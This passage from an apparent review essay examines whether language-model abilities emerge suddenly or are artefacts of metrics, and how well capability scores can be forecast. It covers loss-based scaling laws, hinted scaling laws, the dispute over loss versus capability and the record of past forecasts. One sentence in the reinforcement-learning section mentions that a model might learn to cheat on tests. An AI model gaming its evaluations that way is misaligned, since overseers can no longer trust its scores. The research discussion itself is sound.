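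Berti and colleagues thought the cut-off for the automatic measure was too strict. Models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get 8.5 on that measure, far below the cut-off of 100. This objection is fair for the first count but doesn't affect the second, which used Wei's labels. A better objection to the second count is that it needs a baseline. If most BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answered this by noting that BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways, and the other scores mostly show no jump.

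They also pointed out that if you search through enough combinations of task, metric and model family, some will show a jump by chance. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, there are nearly 90,000 combinations (they wrote about a million, which seems to be a slip).

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported them before. In one experiment, small networks compressed and rebuilt photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then defined a score that counted only the images with an error below a fixed cut-off, and by that score the networks suddenly seemed to gain the ability to rebuild images. They got a similar effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every character in a set correctly. These experiments prove that scoring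 alone can produce a jump, but they can't prove that it produced any particular jump in a language model.

Schaeffer and colleagues won an Outstanding Paper award for this work at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Schaeffer made a stronger claim in public than the three researchers made in the paper, telling Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". In the paper, they wrote that some earlier claims appeared to be mirages, but that their work should not be read as saying language models cannot have emergent abilities.

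### Does a nearly right answer count?

For many purposes, a nearly correct answer isn't much more useful than one that is far off. Jason Wei gave the example of asking ChatGPT for 15 + 23 in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a 2023 reply. The user wants 38, so 37 isn't much more useful than −2.591, even though it is closer, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary.

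*Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Windows on Theory, compares this to learning to jump over a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump increases steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Both descriptions are correct, and which one matters depends on whether the task requires reaching a fixed threshold.

Many real tasks have a threshold for success. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a long calculation can fail at any step. Longer tasks also have sharper thresholds. If the chance of getting each step right rises from 97% to 99.9%, the chance of finishing five steps rises from 86% to 99.5%, but the chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 5% to 90%. A developer who tested only the five-step task would see a good model get slightly better and miss the much larger change on the longer task.

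The same applies to misuse, since an attacker needs software that works. But relying on the all-or-nothing score can mean noticing the risk too late. A model that gets 3% of its answers fully right looks useless on a test that allows one attempt. If each attempt is independent, 100 attempts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one working answer. Someone who can easily check the results would then have most of the ability long before the score jumped.

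A smooth score is better for seeing progress, while an all-or-nothing score is often better for seeing when that progress becomes useful. Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that the best metric depends on what people want, and said they knew of no studies on whether human judgement also has thresholds.

### Some jumps survive smoother scoring

Wei also argued that partial credit does not always remove the jump. Wei and colleagues had plotted performance on three BIG-Bench tasks in which models write out an answer, using every scoring method that BIG-Bench provides. Performance jumped at about the same model size under all of these methods, including those that give partial credit.

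Some of that evidence is shaky, because a metric that gives partial credit can still jump abruptly. One of the scores was BLEU, which compares runs of up to four words with a reference answer. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that BLEU can give zero to a correct three-word answer, because it contains no run of four words to match. Converting the International Phonetic Alphabet into ordinary spelling is a better example, because the loss itself, which is continuous, bends sharply at the model size where the score starts to rise sharply.

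In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues at the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University looked for jumps by plotting scores against training loss instead of model size. They trained over 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the three main models about once every 43 billion tokens during training.

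Models of different sizes with the same loss got about the same scores. On eight of the twelve benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to improve. Those four were MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

To check whether scoring was responsible, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with a continuous measure, the probability that the model gave to the right option. The turning point remained. They also tried the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make jumps disappear in LaMDA. It sums the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better.

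The Brier score improved before the turning point, but Du and colleagues argued that this improvement didn't show any ability to answer the questions. On a four-option test where each option is right equally often, a model that always puts 100% on option A gets a Brier score of 1.5, while one that always puts 25% on each option gets 0.75. The lower score is better, but neither model uses the question. Only a score below 0.75 shows some ability to pick out the right answers, and the models in the experiment first scored below 0.75 at the same turning point as before. Du and colleagues made a similar objection to the LaMDA charts, where they thought only the largest model had done better than guessing.

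In 2022, Wei and colleagues found that on three multiple-choice tasks, the loss on the right option fell as models grew, but so did the loss on the wrong options. The two losses separated only at a certain model size, where accuracy also rose. A smoothly falling loss therefore doesn't necessarily mean that models are gradually getting better at the task.

Du and colleagues found that improvement began suddenly and then continued gradually. They ran the continuous check on only two benchmarks, both multiple-choice. The figure of 2.2 also applies only to their text and their way of splitting it into tokens.

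Other evidence is mixed. Berti and colleagues describe experiments by Gu and others in which models were trained on web text mixed with invented biographies. When the biographies made up less than a certain share of the text, the models memorised almost none of the facts in them, even after seeing each one thousands of times. The threshold also appeared in the loss. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary.

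On the other hand, Sun and Wang, whose work the survey also covers, analysed the scores of 1,186 public models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. Scores followed gradual, sometimes wavy curves, with no sharp transition on any of the twelve benchmarks. This is useful evidence about models as a population, but it doesn't rule out jumps in individual families, because the average will rise gradually if different families jump at different sizes.

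### The part played by luck

Nearly every chart in this debate shows one model at each size. Training a large model is expensive, so hardly anyone repeats it to see if the result would be the same. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, repeated the training hundreds of times with small models.

Each training run has a random seed, which sets the model's starting values and the order of its training data. Zhao and colleagues at Harvard University trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. To make this feasible, the researchers had the models write the answer backwards and added markers showing the position of each digit. They trained 200 models of each size that differed only in their seeds. They did the same with a counting task, using 250 seeds per size.

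At many sizes, some models added the longer numbers well, others mostly failed, and few fell in between. A researcher who trained only one model at each size could therefore get very different charts by chance. On the counting task, one series of runs gave nearly a straight line and another gave a sharp jump, though both used the same data and settings.

An invented example shows how easily this happens. Suppose the chance of a successful run rises steadily across four model sizes, from 20% to 40%, 60% and 80%. Somebody who trains one model per size has about a 54% chance of seeing a single clean jump, which could fall between any two adjacent sizes, and about a 39% chance of seeing the ability appear at one size and vanish at a larger one.

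The real results looked much like this. On addition problems, the most common score jumped at a certain model size, but the average score, the share of successful runs and the average score among successful runs mostly rose gradually.

The researchers then checked whether all-or-nothing scoring had produced the two groups. For each sum, they took the highest loss on any token, then averaged these values over all the sums. This measure is continuous, but one badly wrong digit is enough to raise it. The models still fell into two groups.

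For a more realistic test, they used Qwen2.5, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Training one from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so they took a finished model with half a billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, and trained it further on mixtures of news and MMLU questions. They repeated this with 80 different seeds for each mixture.

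| Share of MMLU questions in the training data | Result across 80 seeds |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most models score near 0% |
| 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| Over 20% | All models at about 25% or more |

Guessing gets 25% on MMLU, so a score near zero means the model isn't giving valid answers. The two groups differed mainly in whether the models had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. Some of the successful models had also recovered knowledge that let them beat guessing. With the 10% mixture, a model three times the size reached the 25% level every time.

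The groups remained when the researchers measured loss on the MMLU answers. According to a statistical test, a single group would produce so clear a split by chance less than one time in a thousand. In some cases, loss also showed separate groups among the weak models that accuracy had hidden. On ordinary training text, however, the losses of all 80 models formed a single smooth cluster.

Zhao and colleagues' results conflict with both the view that jumps come only from scoring and the view that an ability needs a particular model size. A continuous measure should have merged the two groups of models if scoring alone caused the jumps, but it still separated models that had learned the skill from others of the same size that had not. Models of the same size should also have behaved alike if the ability needed a particular size, yet some learned to add long numbers at sizes where most failed.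 The size at which a published chart jumps may therefore be well above the smallest size at which a model can learn the skill.

Models still had to reach a minimum size to succeed at the addition task. Successful models first appeared when the network had three layers, or when each layer had two attention heads (the parts that look back at earlier tokens). Below that, no random seed produced a successful model. The change from no successes to a mixture of successes and failures was itself abrupt.

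It is uncertain how far this applies to the largest models. The addition and counting models were tiny and trained on a single task. The Qwen models had already learned MMLU, so the experiment measured how they relearned part of it after damage. Nobody has trained hundreds of copies of a leading model with different seeds, and nobody can currently afford to. Chance might matter less at that scale, because larger models succeeded more reliably in these experiments.

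### Why a smooth curve is not yet a forecast

The two sides now disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Wei and colleagues themselves found that loss improved on all six BIG-Bench tasks they checked while the scores were still near chance, so both sides accept that scores can hide progress. In a reply, Wei concedes that the curve might look continuous if someone trained enough models of intermediate size, and defends the narrower claim that performance is flat up to some size and then rises. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all of them. Researchers still do not know which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model.

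Schaeffer and colleagues drew their smooth curves through results from models that already existed. A forecaster has results only from smaller models and must extend the curve to a size nobody has trained, then convert the forecast into the score that matters. Small errors grow in the conversion. On a task with 100 steps, a forecast of 97% accuracy per step implies the model will complete the task 5% of the time. A forecast of 98% implies 13%, and a forecast of 99% implies 37%.

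The forecaster also has to know what the steps are. Windows on Theory points out that people may not know how to break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts until they have solved it. If chance matters as much as it did in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the forecaster also needs the probability that a training run will succeed, which can't be estimated from a single small model.

As of 2023, Wei had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could use a smooth measure to predict exact-match or multiple-choice scores. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's loss on some tests from models with about a thousandth of the compute, but Wei thought other behaviours were unpredictable even from models with half the compute.

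## Can a particular ability be forecast before the model is trained?

When Wei expressed those doubts in 2023, OpenAI had just published one of the first such forecasts, for GPT-4. Researchers have since tried to forecast scores on dozens of tests. Some of their methods work well, but the researchers have also found new reasons to share Wei's doubts.

Most of these forecasts take two steps. First, researchers train a series of small models that differ mainly in compute and use a scaling law to estimate the loss of a much larger one. Next, they fit a curve that links loss to the test score and use it to predict the larger model's score from its estimated loss. Loss is a useful intermediate measure because models of different sizes with the same loss tend to get similar scores, as Du and colleagues found.

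For the second step, researchers often use a formula discussed by Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*:

y = a · exp(c · x) + b

Here y is the test score and x measures the model's error on validation text, which developers keep out of the training data. The constants a, b and c come from fitting the formula to the small models' results. Suppose x is the loss and every question has four options. Then b is about 0.25, the score from guessing, and c is negative, so the score rises as the loss falls. With invented values of a = 20 and c = −2, the formula gives these scores:

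| Loss | Score |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | 38% |
| 2.3 | 45% |
| 2.1 | 55% |
| 1.9 | 70% |

Each 0.2 drop in the loss multiplies the part of the score above chance by about 1.5. If you plot the scores against exp(c · x) instead of x, they lie on a straight line, which is easy to extend.

Any error in the first step carries over into the second. At a loss of 1.9, an error of 0.05 in the predicted loss shifts the forecast by about 5 percentage points, and 0.05 is roughly how much the loss falls with ten times the compute. The formula also has no upper limit, and in this example it gives a score above 100% at a loss of 1.6, so it can only hold over a limited range.

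### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI described two forecasts in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The first was for GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, based on models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI made it shortly after the training run started, without using partial results, and it was accurate.

The second was for an ability people care about, writing working programs. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems in Python, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI skipped the loss and went straight from compute (C) to pass rate, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute:

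average of −log(pass rate) = α · C^(−k)

The constants α and k are positive, so the left side shrinks as compute grows. If it falls from 2.3 to 0.4, the typical pass rate rises from about 10% to 67%. The left side is a smooth measure of the kind Schaeffer and colleagues recommended, and OpenAI could convert it back into a pass rate, which a programmer would recognise.

But the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the formula can't be used if a small model never solves a problem. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the series solved at least once in many attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published chart shows an accurate forecast for the third-easiest group. OpenAI reported that its forecasts for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

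The report also described a failure of forecasting. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was a sensible decision, even when a sensible bet happened to lose. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extending the earlier results would have wrongly predicted a bad score.

OpenAI registered its HumanEval forecasts before GPT-4 finished training, which makes them better evidence that abilities can be predicted than a curve fitted afterwards. But OpenAI chose the test itself, and its report omitted GPT-4's size and compute, so outsiders could not reproduce the forecast. The forecast also covered only problems that small models could sometimes solve, so it provides little evidence about whether people can predict the abilities they worry about, which small models seem to lack entirely.

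### Only 18 tasks out of 46

Lourie and colleagues checked how often the two-step method works. They went back to 46 tasks from a 2024 paper by Gadre and colleagues, which has the optimistic title *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly enough to follow the formula. The other 28 fell into five patterns:

- On inverse tasks, scores got worse as the models improved at predicting text.
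- On nonmonotonic tasks, scores changed direction, for instance by rising and then falling.
- On noisy tasks, scores improved but varied too much for a useful forecast.
- On trendless tasks, scores had no visible relation to loss.
- On breakthrough tasks, scores stayed flat and then rose steeply, as in the debate over emergence.

Sudden jumps in ability are only one way a forecast can fail. Models can also get worse at some tasks as they get better at predicting text, and a developer who worried only about emergence would miss those tasks.

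Even a clean trend can depend on a choice that looks unimportant, such as which text is used for validation. Lourie and colleagues compared validation on C4, a collection of web pages, with validation on a collection of code in 100 programming languages. They looked at models trained on C4 and others trained on a different dataset, RedPajama. One of the tests was CoQA, in which a model answers questions in a conversation about a passage.

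The RedPajama models seemed better when the validation text was web pages, because they reached a given CoQA score at a higher loss, but the C4 models seemed better when it was code. The models and their CoQA scores were the same in both cases.

The likely reason is that RedPajama contains a lot of code and C4 contains very little. Training on RedPajama lowers a model's loss on code without necessarily helping it answer questions about a passage, so its code loss makes it look better at CoQA than it is. This is a problem when comparing two companies' models by loss, since companies train on different data.

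Whether an ability can be forecast can also depend on the details of the test. Studies by Gadre et al. and Magnusson et al. shared ten tasks, three of which showed different trends in the two sets of results. On CommonsenseQA, where the two teams gave the models different numbers of answer choices, scores rose and fell in one study and closely followed a scaling law in the other.

BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second study because the models' losses were too similar. A trend appeared when the losses covered a wider range. Some of the 28 failures could therefore come from how the experiments were run, as some failures of scaling laws for loss did. Lourie and colleagues accept this possibility and describe their result as a finding about current practice.

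If no single formula fits every task, forecasters can use a neural network instead. In January 2026 Hu and colleagues trained one to predict a model's scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. On 66 tasks, its average error was smaller than that of a standard curve. The network can learn irregular trends that a formula would miss. However, it needs results from part of a model's training, so it's better at predicting how a training run will continue than how a model will perform before its training starts.

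### Making the test easier

Small models often score close to zero on hard tests, which leaves nothing to extrapolate. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues at Stanford University got around this in *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026). They gave small models enough help with a test to get some answers right, measured how much difference the help made, and then calculated how a large model would do without it.

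The method has four steps:

1. Take a test that comes with worked solutions, and add part of the solution to each question. The hint level, H, runs from 0 (no help) to 1 (the whole worked solution).
2. Test each small model at eleven hint levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.
3. Fit one curve to all the scores, with both compute and hint level as inputs.
4. Put the large model's compute into the curve, set H to zero, and read off the score.

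The curve is

score = max(F, L + (A − L) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the base-10 logarithm of compute, so it goes up by one each time compute rises tenfold. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A is the highest score the curve can reach, and L is the lower end of the S. F is a floor, so the score stays at F until the S rises above it. The three β values determine how much the score improves with compute and hints.

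An invented example shows why this works. Set F and L to 0, A to 1, β₁ to 1.5, β₂ to 6 and β₃ to −35.6. The scores are then:

| Training compute | No hint | Half the solution | Whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 0.4% | 7% | 60% |
| 10^21 | 2% | 25% | 87% |
| 10^22 | 7% | 60% | 97% |
| 10^23 | 25% | 87% | 99% |

Suppose a laboratory has trained only the two smallest models. Without hints they score 0.4% and 2%, a difference that is hard to detect with a test of 100 questions. With half the solution they score 7% and 25%, which is easy to measure. In this example, giving a model half the solution raises its score as much as a hundredfold increase in compute, so the model at 10^22 scores 7% without the hint, the same as the model at 10^20 with it. The laboratory can estimate the size of this effect from the small models alone and use it to fill in the bottom row.

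Results from real models were close to this pattern. The researchers tested Delphi, a series of public models trained at twelve levels of compute from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 operations, on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems. The largest model got 25.9% right, while every model below 10^22 operations got between 0.5% and 2%. The hinted law, fitted only to models trained with at most 10^20 operations, a thousandth of the target's compute, forecast the largest model's score to within 3 percentage points. A standard law fitted to the same models forecast a score 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10^22 operations reduced the error only to 12 points.

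That forecast used help from a stronger model rather than partial solutions, which weak models can't do much with. Delphi models trained with fewer than 10^22 operations scored at most 12% when shown the opening part of a worked solution, or even all of it. The stronger model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had the full solution in its prompt and influenced each token of the answer. At every step, the researchers multiplied its raw score for each possible next token by H and added the result to the weaker model's score. This works well only if both models split text into tokens the same way.

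For most of the other forecasts, the team averaged two predictions, each based on a different kind of partial solution. One kind showed only the first part of the solution, and the other hid random words throughout it. The forecasts covered five families of models and three tests, including AIME, an American mathematics competition, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects. The median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the standard method.

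The biggest improvement came where the standard method had very little data. From the two smallest models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the standard method predicted that the largest would score nearly 100% on AIME. The actual score was 12%, and the hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

The averaging is somewhat suspect because, on Delphi, it relied on two large errors that happened to cancel. Hiding random words gave forecasts that were much too low beyond a tenfold increase in compute, and showing the first part gave forecasts that were much too high. Nobody has explained why these errors should keep cancelling.

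Luck in training also affects how accurate a forecast is. The accurate Delphi forecasts used several models at each level of compute, trained with different random seeds. Their average error, across nine choices of which small models to include, was 3.3 points, compared with 10.2 points when only one seed was used per level. A company that trains each small model only once to save money could lose much of this accuracy.

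Van Adrichem and colleagues tested their method on models that already existed, and they chose the shape of the curve after looking at results from models of all sizes. OpenAI's registered forecast for GPT-4 was a stricter test in that respect. Delphi was also the only one of the five model families designed for studying scaling. The improvement over the standard method is large enough that I expect it to hold up in a stricter test, but someone still has to publish a hinted forecast before training the large model.

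### A forecast needs a test

All these methods start with an existing test. OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's programming score because HumanEval existed. Nobody could have forecast performance on the recidivism predictions that Ganguli and colleagues studied until someone thought to test a language model on them.

Hints make this limit tighter, because each question also needs a correct worked solution, which unsolved problems don't have. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki reported that a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. A benchmark of school problems could have given a rough warning that mathematical ability was improving, but it could not have shown which open problems would be solved.

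In Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky complains more broadly that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. That goes too far if it includes benchmark scores, some of which researchers can now forecast from loss. It's a fair complaint about the mathematics, where a forecast would have had to name both the ability and the loss in advance.

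Evaluators can write tests for dangerous abilities, but the tests are expensive to run. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at a cyberattack exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a leading model. They suggest giving a weaker model a hint by replaying the first part of a successful attack and letting the model finish it, but they have not tried this yet.

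Hints can reduce the number of attempts needed to compare weak models. On AIME, a ranking based on one hinted attempt per problem was as accurate as one based on about five attempts without hints. But when scores are near zero, the right ranking isn't always clear. On Humanity's Last Exam, ranking seven weak models by average score showed almost no agreement with ranking them by how often at least one of 50 attempts succeeded. Someone worried about misuse may care more about the second measure, because an attacker can try many times.

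### Equal loss, unequal ability

Everything so far assumes that lower loss goes with better performance. In November and December 2026, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic argued in public about how far that is true.

Pachocki started the exchange by publishing OpenAI's loss figures and proposing perplexity as a shared measure of progress. He argued that AI developers use many techniques, but most of them only harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict text. Prediction is equivalent to compression. If a model gives the next token a probability p, a computer can store that token in about −log₂(p) bits, so a better predictor makes a smaller file. A loss of 0.91, the figure for GPT-4, equals 1.31 bits per token, and a loss of 0.76 equals 1.10 bits. He argued that a model has to capture more and more of what the text is about to compress it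 that far.

Kaplan agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The objection was to using it as a limit on finished models, because loss leaves out reinforcement learning. To show the size of the gap, Kaplan set OpenAI's own losses against scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the measure from Epoch AI that combines many tests. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) report these values:

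| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

(Losses from the two companies can't be compared.)

GPT-4o and o3 have practically the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than either model, which raised its score 10 points above GPT-4o's but left it 12 points below o3's. A limit on loss alone could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

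Kaplan concluded that loss tends to set a minimum for a model's abilities but not a maximum. That seems right, and it explains why both scientists have a point. GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o partly because of better pretraining, as Pachocki would expect. But a forecaster who knew only the losses would have ranked GPT-4.5 and o3 in the wrong order.

OpenAI's longer record is even stronger evidence against forecasting abilities from loss alone. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that period therefore came from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models. Pretraining did not begin to improve quickly again until GPT-5.3.

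OpenAI's loss dropped suddenly in early 2026, but two indices of ability show no matching break in their trends. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that gains a lot from writing out long chains of reasoning could outperform another with the same loss. METR says its note on this had less review than its usual research.

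Some of the mismatch may come from how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, their losses per token are 0.90 and 1.00. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspected that the shape of OpenAI's chart was an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of held-out data.

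A company could also manipulate its model's perplexity. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite on any text with a Z in it, however capable it is otherwise. Nobody would build such a model by accident, but it shows that high perplexity doesn't prove that a model is weak.

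### Can gains from reinforcement learning be predicted?

If reinforcement learning can add 20 points to an index without changing the loss, forecasters need a scaling law for it too. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) looked for one in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip). They found that scores during a stable training run follow an S-shaped curve:

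score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling it approaches. C is the compute used so far on reinforcement learning, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, B is 1, and M is 10,000 GPU-hours. It reaches 40% after 10,000 GPU-hours, 53% after 50,000 and 56% after 100,000. Doubling the compute from 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours adds only 3 points, which a company would want to know before paying for the extra compute.

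In their longest run, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. They also found that some training choices raise the ceiling, while others mainly affect how fast the model reaches it. A method that leads early can therefore finish behind, so researchers who compare only short runs may pick the wrong one.

Khatri and colleagues' forecast was accurate, but it extrapolated much less far than the forecasts for pretraining. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's programming scores from models with a thousandth of its compute, whereas Khatri and colleagues extrapolated a run already under way to twice its length. They scored the models on held-out maths problems of the same kind as the training problems. A developer can't tell from a good forecast on those problems how the same training will affect the model's legal advice, or whether the model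 will learn to cheat on tests.

There is some evidence of a steadier trend across the industry. Ivanov measured the loss of the pretrained models behind 19 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He then fitted a straight-line formula that predicts a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from that loss and the finished model's release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so improvements outside pretraining accounted for about 52% of the pace, with a margin from 35% to 75%.

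The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Ivanov also corrected for differences in tokens and got much the same result whether the loss was measured on code, web pages or other text. This makes OpenAI's use of code a less likely explanation for the odd shape of its chart, though OpenAI's own models could behave differently.

However, the release date only stands in for the causes of the trend, which include everything that improved over the 18 months, such as reinforcement learning, better data for later training, and more computing time per answer. If developers ran out of good tasks to train on, the trend could end, and the formula would not predict it. Ivanov also doubts that the result would hold if companies agreed to cap loss. They would then have a strong incentive to put more effort into the other methods, and the 6.9 points a year might rise.

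Outsiders also often don't know how much compute a model used, which these formulas need as an input. Faisal reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, far less than outsiders had estimated. Anyone who had put those estimates into a scaling law would have started from the wrong number, even if the law itself was accurate.

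## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Most public forecasts of AI come from surveys, expert panels and essays, and few of the people who make them know how much compute the next model will use. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of these forecasts with what happened and found that most had been too cautious. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they expected within six months took between six and 18 months.

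The table lists the main forecasts. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of hard programming problems. METR's 80% time horizon is the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time, where length is measured by how long a human expert needs.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
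| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
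| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | AI researchers: about 2054 (median) | OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026 |

Forecasters did get some things right. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any. In March 2025, Todd also argued that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: pretraining, reinforcement learning, more computing time per answer, and better software for running models as agents. All four have kept working so far.

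Todd's scoring is biased towards finding underestimates, because it took place in October and many of the forecasts were for the end of 2026. A forecast that is too low can be proved wrong as soon as the real figure passes it, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline. Todd's own median forecast for the revenue of leading AI companies at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may turn out too high. But this bias can't explain a miss as large as 32% against 94%.

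Todd also made five formal forecasts, which Todd calls rushed. Three fell within the stated range and two were much too low, as Todd openly admits. Still, the conclusion that nearly everyone was too cautious favors Todd's own position, since Todd argued in 2025 that human-level AI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030.

### What the panel and the researchers said

Todd's formal forecasts were answers to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The survey's reports show how such errors arose.

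The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports survey answers collected from 20 November to 20 December 2025. The median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

Five years of expected progress had arrived within weeks, but a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved and 14% means about two. Before GPT-5.2, the four leading models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 raised that total to five. If the set behind Todd's figure of 53% was the same size, that score means eight problems solved.

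The miss on the time horizon is smaller than the table suggests. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panelists answered this question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. When the survey opened, the longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That exceeded the public's forecast and came close to the other two more than seven months before the forecast date.

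Superforecasters were sometimes less cautious than the other groups. The panel's median superforecaster expected a model to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. Since 2025, superforecasters had also changed their minds about how important AI will be by 2040 more than experts had.

The figure of 2054 is the median answer from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They estimated when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carried a $1 million prize. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of these in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the survey's median.

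Answers to such surveys are unstable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked, describes an earlier survey of AI researchers. In a single year, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047. The date for full automation of labour moved 48 years closer, but only to 2116. Changing the wording of a question can shift answers by 10 to 15 years. Even a 15-year shift would only move the 2054 forecast to 2039, so wording alone is unlikely to explain the error in the mathematics forecast.

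### A scenario that ran fast and a sceptic who was too gloomy

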